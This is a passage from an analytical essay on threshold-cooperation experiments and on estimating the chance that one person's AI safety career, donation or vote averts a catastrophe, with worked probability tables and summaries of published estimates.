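If uncertainty about the threshold discourages people, better information might encourage them. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people playing a version of Dannenberg's game. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had an average 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42% for groups that knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Other groups started with the wide range and received a surprise warning after the fifth round. The chance was 38% when the warning narrowed the range to $84–156. It rose to 61% when the warning narrowed the range to $108–132, but that improvement was not statistically significant.

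Groups that received the more precise warning gave $124 on average, and only one in five reached the $132 that would have removed all risk. Suppose six players have given $20 each, for a total of $120. If one of them gives another $2, that player's expected payout rises by only $0.25, but the combined expected payout of the other five rises by $7.50. If all six give another $2 instead, the group's expected payout rises from $66 to $108.

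In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026) then asked what happens when a warning reveals that more effort is needed than people thought. They recruited 750 people in the UK and put them into groups of five, with 25 groups in each of six versions of the game. Each player had 40 tokens and could give up to four per round for ten rounds. The table shows how many groups gave at least 100 or 150 tokens.

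| Threshold at the start | Threshold after a warning | Gave at least 100 | Gave at least 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No warning | 100% | Not compared |
| 50 to 150 | No warning | 80% | Not compared |
| 150 | No warning | Nearly all | 64% |
| 100 to 200 | No warning | Nearly all | 28% |
| 50 to 150 | 135 to 165 | About 90% | 28% |
| 50 to 150 | 145 to 155 | 100% | 36% |

Uncertainty around a threshold of 100 tokens didn't significantly change how much groups gave, though slightly fewer of them reached 100. Uncertainty around 150 tokens reduced both contributions and the number of groups that reached 150. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the best total for a group was about 144 tokens, so a group that fell just short of 150 may have been cooperating almost perfectly.

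Even among groups that knew the threshold was 150, more than a third failed to reach it. They had less to gain from success than groups with a threshold of 100. A player who gives an equal share keeps 20 tokens if the threshold is 100 but only 10 if it is 150, while a player who gives nothing keeps 4 tokens after the catastrophe in both cases.

The warnings came late, but they made people give more in the second half. A group that had given 60 tokens after five rounds, about the best amount for the group under the original range, needed another 90 to reach 150. Its players could give at most 100 more, so nearly all of them had to give the maximum in every remaining round.

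Cooperation also fell much less in these repeated games than in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, where students chose only once. Players may build trust more easily when they can watch each other give, though the games differ in other ways too. Even an uncertain threshold seems better for cooperation than no threshold, as Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) found in another experiment.

### Other people's behaviour and one's own decision

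Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line depends on what a chip returns to its buyer. That amount doesn't change with the number of players, but the total return to all players does. With 10,000 players instead of ten, and the same chips, loss and 100–200 range, an expensive chip would still return €0.20 to its buyer but €2,000 to the players as a whole. Selfish players would find it no more attractive than before, so their refusal to buy it is no evidence that it isn't worth buying for the group.

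The selfish calculation is a reasonable starting point for governments negotiating a treaty, since a large country would suffer a noticeable share of the loss. One person who gives money to prevent a global catastrophe gets almost nothing back either way, and so must have some other reason for giving. Whether that person ought to count everyone else's losses is a moral question that experiments cannot answer by measuring how many students did so.

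The games give an impartial contributor evidence about how much other people will give in total. They suggest that non-binding pledges are a poor guide to that total when the threshold is very uncertain, and that many people give only if others do. In Dannenberg's game, 40% of players who didn't know the odds said they had given less than planned because the others gave little, compared with 3% of players who knew the threshold. When the threshold was uncertain, groups that gave more in the first round also gave more later.

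If early gifts cause later ones, the effective contribution d is larger than the gift. But some groups may have had more generous members, who gave more both early and late.

These experiments don't provide a value of f for a real catastrophe, because the experimenters chose the range and, except in the ambiguous versions, told the players the odds. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that nobody knows whether a range of 100 tokens corresponds to the uncertainty countries face about the climate. Contributions in these games also add up, which real efforts may not do. *One bad apple spoils the barrel* studies cases, such as keeping terrorists out of a secure area, where the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is. In such cases, extra effort by anyone else leaves d at zero, however high f is.

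## What one person's contribution to AI safety can be expected to achieve

Someone deciding whether to work on AI safety needs to know how likely their work is to avert a catastrophe. Thornley used the example of God's coin toss to show that this chance can be tiny even when the catastrophe is likely.

Some readers defended the reply that AI safety can't be a Pascal's mugging because the risk is high, arguing that people who say this are usually discussing what a government or the whole world should do. Thornley agreed that if the risk is high, the world can probably do something about it. The economist Charles Jones (2025) also considers what society should do. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones finds that spending 5% of GDP a year on catastrophic AI risk could be justified, depending on how effective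 the spending is. But an individual donor still needs an estimate of what their own donation changes.

Thornley is optimistic about individuals because a president or the head of an AI company is at most about four acquaintances away. This is weak evidence, because it is true of almost everybody. If each of four people in a chain has a 10% chance of being convinced and passing the message on, it arrives 1 time in 10,000. At 1% each, it arrives 1 time in 100 million, and the president still has to act on it. A commenter with experience of policymakers says they are reasonably easy to reach, which would shorten the chain, but offers no evidence that one conversation does more good than almost anything else.

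Another commenter argues that if many small acts add up to a large reduction in risk, the worry about Pascal's mugging must be mistaken, because no one would contribute if everyone heeded it, and all would be worse off. This is a good argument for the group to act, but how much one member adds depends on the gap between the work needed and the work that others will do.

### One career under three credences

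Suppose a career adds 40 person-years of safety work, and a catastrophe kills 8 billion people if the total falls short of the threshold. The table compares three credences about the gap between the total and the threshold. Each peak is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10,000 person-years.

| Credence about the total without this career | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that the career is decisive | Expected lives saved |
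|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 50,000 short to 50,000 over | 50% | 1 in 2,500 | 3.2 million |
| One peak, at 50,000 short | Almost 100% | 6 in a billion | 48 |
| Two equal peaks, at 50,000 short and 50,000 over | 50% | 6 in a billion | 48 |

Catastrophe is as likely as not under both the even credence and the credence with two peaks, yet the career is about 67,000 times as likely to be decisive under the even one. The chance of catastrophe is half as high with two peaks as with one, but the career's chance of being decisive is the same. Thornley is therefore right that the chance of catastrophe can't settle the question.

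The low figure requires great confidence about how much safety work the world needs. If the single peak has a standard deviation of 20,000 instead of 10,000, the career has about a 1 in 29,000 chance of being decisive. Someone who keeps the narrow peak but moves 1% of their credence to the even distribution gets about 1 in 250,000, or 32,000 expected lives. It is hard to see what evidence could justify less doubt than that. But the 1 in 2,500 figure isn't a safe default either. If the gap is equally likely to be any value up to 5 million person-years in either direction, the chance is again 1 in 250,000.

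The commenter's point about groups also looks different with these numbers. If 1,250 people each contribute a 40-year career, they add 50,000 person-years. When the estimated shortfall has a single peak at 50,000 person-years, this raises the chance of success from almost nothing to 50%, an average of 1 in 2,500 per person. But judging one career by the group's chance of success makes sense only if the others will join.

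### Published estimates and the shapes they assume

Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of slowing AI development. Published estimates therefore start with a guess about the whole field's effect and derive one person's contribution from it.

*How much does work in AI safety help the world?* presents Cotton-Barratt's method, which needs three guesses: the total risk from AI, the share of bad outcomes that doubling the safety community would avert, and the community's size when dangerous systems arrive. With a risk of 10%, a share of 10% and 10,000 people, each person has a 1 in a million chance of averting a catastrophe. A commenter complained that the method had replaced their confusion about the original question with confusion about the total risk and the effect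 of doubling. The post suggests 1 in 10 billion as a benchmark. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, so anyone whose career has a much smaller chance than that of averting a catastrophe could probably make better use of their share of influence over the future. Even the 6 in a billion in the table is 60 times this benchmark.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures careers in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk. It uses three models, which give very different answers:

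- The first assumes logarithmic returns and supposes that 100,000 people would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. One more person then averts 49 microdooms. The figure matches a field of about 350 people, and with 2,000 people the same formula gives about 9.
- The second credits 350 people with a cut of 10 percentage points and assumes that a tenth of them achieve 90% of it. The average person averts 286 microdooms and the median person 31.
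- The third draws a straight line from 350 people to 10,000, who together cut the risk by 10 points. Each extra person averts 10 microdooms.

The 286 is an average effect, so the next person's effect may differ. A commenter raised this problem with Taylor's *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* (2022), which divided the field's chance of averting disaster by the number of people in it. The commenter argued that the chance with 500 people is probably much more than half the chance with 1,000, and proposed a relative risk reduction of 5% to 10% for each doubling of total effort. Taylor then added a correction for marginal effects.

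Estimating one person's marginal effect instead of the average effect changes the result only modestly. Suppose catastrophe is certain without safety work, and 1,000 people together have a 10% chance of averting it. The average effect is then a 1 in 10,000 chance per person. If we assume instead that each doubling of effort removes 5% to 10% of the risk, someone who adds a thousandth to the total effort has between a 1 in 14,000 and a 1 in 7,000 chance of averting catastrophe.

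Two estimates from 2026 are lower. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* assumes a 50% chance that 2,500 researchers cut the risk by 5 percentage points over five years, and divides the expected reduction equally among them. Its pessimistic version assumes 10,000 researchers and a 1% chance of a 1-point cut over twenty years. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* assumes a 5% reduction in risk per doubling. It credits a new graduate with 1.7 quality-adjusted years of work before AI overtakes human researchers, out of a field total of about 15,000, and counts only 30% of that work because somebody else might have done the rest. The author later found that the post's figure for the risk of catastrophe was wrong and warned that other numbers might be too, so the table uses 10% instead.

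| Estimate | Assumed relation between work and risk | Chance that one person averts a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| *Microdooms*, logarithmic model | Each doubling of the field helps equally | 1 in 20,000 |
| *Microdooms*, skewed model | Present effect divided unequally among 350 people | 1 in 3,500 on average; 1 in 32,000 for the median person |
| *Microdooms*, straight-line model | Each extra person helps equally | 1 in 100,000 |
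| *Expected utility gain*, middle case | Field's effect divided equally | 1 in 100,000 |
| *Expected utility gain*, low case | Field's effect divided equally | 1 in 100 million |
| *Expected value of working on AI safety*, with a 10% risk | Each doubling of total effort helps equally | 1 in 4 million |

Dividing the field's effect by its headcount assumes that every unit of work is equally likely to be decisive, and estimates per doubling amount to a log-uniform credence. None of these models has a peak far from the present total or a valley around it. Their results are therefore no evidence against the credences that gave 6 in a billion, since the models exclude such credences by assumption. A commenter under Taylor's post describes someone who thinks that one brilliant researcher will never make AI safe but that an organisation with a hundred times as much talent might, a belief that a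 logarithmic curve can't represent.

A threshold isn't the only possibility. In Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), danger accumulates while each model is in use and with each gain in capability, and any addition to safety knowledge, however small, scales down the later danger. In the baseline scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These figures rest on judgements about risk, many of them from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

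In a model like this, the starting risk makes much less difference to what a career is worth. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard. Suppose one career lowers H by a ten-thousandth of its value. Its chance of averting a catastrophe is then about 1 in 46,000 if the starting risk is 25%, 1 in 29,000 if it is 75% and 1 in 220,000 if it is 99%. These chances differ by less than a factor of eight, while those for the three credences about a single threshold differ by a factor of 67,000.

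### Insiders, researchers, donors and voters

People inside an AI company can influence decisions that only a few people make. Suppose nine people vote on a safeguard that would cut the risk of catastrophe by a hundredth of a percentage point, and the side that looks weaker has a 30% chance of winning. If a member's probability distribution over the other eight votes has a single peak, Ord's bound for elections gives that member at least a 7.5% chance of being decisive. Voting for the safeguard then has at least about a 1 in 130,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. In *Career update*, the security researcher Carlini gives the chance to influence frontier models before their release as the main reason for joining Anthropic. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes Carlsmith's move from a foundation to a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's model Claude.

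Institutions' decisions may greatly affect the risk of an AI takeover. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts that risk at 7% if institutions make the strongest effort and 75% if they make almost none. One of the plans in between relies on a small team with limited computing power inside a company. These estimates compare whole situations, so they don't show how far one employee could move a company from one to another. An insider's influence is also mostly limited to their own company, while its competitors keep building AI.

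Researchers can help every company at once if they publish methods that work. Their results vary so much that the average in the skewed microdooms model is higher than what nine out of ten people achieve. Taylor recommends that newcomers use the average anyway, because they don't yet know where they will fall, and reconsider once they find out. A commenter replies that newcomers often have some evidence of where they will fall. For example, somebody who has published research and can get into a leading doctoral programme should expect to achieve more than somebody who hasn't.

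*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* assumes that a person-year costs $70,000 to $150,000, so a donor would need between $2.8 million and $6 million to fund 40 person-years of work. It also supposes that the whole field has cut existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. Dividing the field's cost by its effect gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point. A gift of $100,000 would then have a chance of between 1 in 180,000 and 1 in 125 million of averting a catastrophe. SoGive, the organisation that commissioned the estimate, suspected that the field's effect could be larger. Donors may need to redirect their money over time, which they can do more easily than researchers can change their expertise. In a comment under *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel notes that AI changes faster than global health, so estimates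 of what a donation achieves go out of date sooner.

Voters have the smallest chance of averting a catastrophe but also give up the least time. If a vote in a swing state has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and the better candidate would lower the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, the vote has a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting one. That saves 0.8 lives in expectation for perhaps an hour's effort. Averaged over the roughly 80,000 hours in a 40-year career, an hour of safety work is worth about 50 such votes with the even credence from the worked example, but with either of the peaked credences it takes about 1,300 hours of safety work to match one vote.

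### Replaceable work and harmful work

The change in the final total, d, may be close to zero if somebody equally good would have taken the job. Counting only 30% of the 40-year career leaves 12 person-years, and with the even credence the chance of being decisive falls from 1 in 2,500 to about 1 in 8,300. The 30% is a guess. The student who chose it for the 2026 estimate notes that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, grow 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. This may mean that capable researchers are scarce, but it could also mean that jobs are scarce, which would make each person hired easier to replace. Taylor thinks replaceability is less of a problem in AI safety than in most fields because the field has so much room to grow. That is more plausible for someone who starts a new project than for someone who wins a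 competitive job.

The possibility of doing harm is more serious, because it can change the sign of the estimate. Commenters under Taylor's post list several ways for safety work to backfire:

- Researchers may give decision-makers a false sense of security.
- Warnings about powerful AI may attract people who want to build it.
- Publishing an impressive insight may spread dangerous information.
- Fixing small failures may remove the shocks that would have led society to prepare for large ones.

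The worry about attracting builders has some history behind it. According to *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, the rationality community, where many people worry about AI risk, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A commenter on the 2026 student estimate believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development.

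If 2,000 people work on safety and one of them brings the first dangerous system a week closer, the field loses about 38 person-years of work, almost as much as a 40-year career adds.

The student suggested modelling this as a 90% chance that safety work lowers the risk by 10% per doubling and a 10% chance that it raises it by the same amount. This modest doubt about whether the work helps or harms only cuts the expected reduction from 10% to 8%. At 55% confidence the expected reduction is 1%, and at 50% it is zero. Taylor replies that extinction is a relatively clear case, so the side effects would have to be very bad to outweigh the benefits. But people who agree that extinction would be terrible may still disagree about which projects make it less likely. The commenter gives more useful advice, which is not to start a career in AI safety without a theory of why past work did harm and a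 plan for avoiding the same mistake.

### Refusing to act on small chances

Some people accept the expected values but still refuse to give up much for a tiny chance of making a difference. Lewis (2023), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, replies that people routinely guard against one-in-a-million risks. Engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, and a pilot who skips a briefing or some training adds only a fraction of that risk. Most people still admire pilots who prepare for emergencies they will probably never face.

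By this standard, a 1 in 2,500 chance is large enough to act on, and so are most of the published estimates. It is unclear whether a chance of 6 in a billion is. Airlines can see whether their precautions work because they make millions of flights, but an AI safety researcher may never find out whether their work helped.

A fixed cut-off for ignoring small chances gives inconsistent answers, because the size of a chance depends on how one divides up the work. A career with a 1 in 2,500 chance of being decisive has a 1 in 100,000 chance in each of its 40 years and about a 1 in 200 million chance in each hour. Someone who ignores every chance below one in a million would approve of the career as a whole but see no reason to work any particular hour of it.

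A donor can also discount unlikely successes gradually. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how much this can change a tool's scores for charitable funds. With ordinary expected values, the AI fund has a very large positive score for a donor who cares about the far future. Another setting gives less and less weight to outcomes above the 97.5th percentile, and none above the 99.9th. Under that setting, the AI fund's score becomes negative and about 25 times as large in magnitude, while the score of GiveWell, which funds global health charities, falls by about 1%.

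This setting gives the worst outcomes full weight but discounts the best ones, so it reflects a special concern about doing harm as well as doubt about long shots. That may be reasonable for a donor, and Rethink Priorities notes that very risk-averse people may avoid funds with a high enough chance of raising existential risk. But such donors need evidence about which projects backfire, and a rule about small probabilities can't provide it.

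### Contributions that depend less on the threshold

The value of recruiting depends on the threshold almost as much as the value of doing the work oneself. A person who recruits ten others for full careers multiplies d by ten, but with the single peak at 50,000 person-years short, the recruits' combined chance of being decisive is still only about 6 in 100 million. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point would take roughly 670 recruits. Recruits who can move between projects depend less on any one threshold, because they can leave a project that turns out to be hopeless or already has enough people.

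A delay also gives the field more time, which helps most when the threshold is near. Part of its value doesn't depend on safety work, because postponing even a certain catastrophe by a month would give 8 billion people another month of life, or about 670 million years in total. Someone with a one-in-a-million chance of causing that delay would add about 670 expected years of life, minus whatever people lose by waiting a month longer for AI's benefits.

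Information about the threshold can be valuable even when the person who finds it could never do enough work to reach the threshold. Suppose 1,250 people are ready to spend their careers on one of two safety methods. One method is impossible and the other needs about 50,000 more person-years, with the same standard deviation of 10,000 as before, but nobody knows which is which. If they all work on one method chosen at random, they have a 25% chance of success. If they learn from a study which method is possible, their chance rises to 50%. A researcher with a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing that study in time therefore has a 1 in 4,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, without adding any person-years to either method.

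The example depends on 1,250 people changing their plans when they see the evidence. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) measures the value of research on global catastrophic risks by how much more cost-effectively people could reduce those risks if the research removed their uncertainty. By that measure, a study that locates the threshold exactly is worth nothing if everyone would have done the same work without it.
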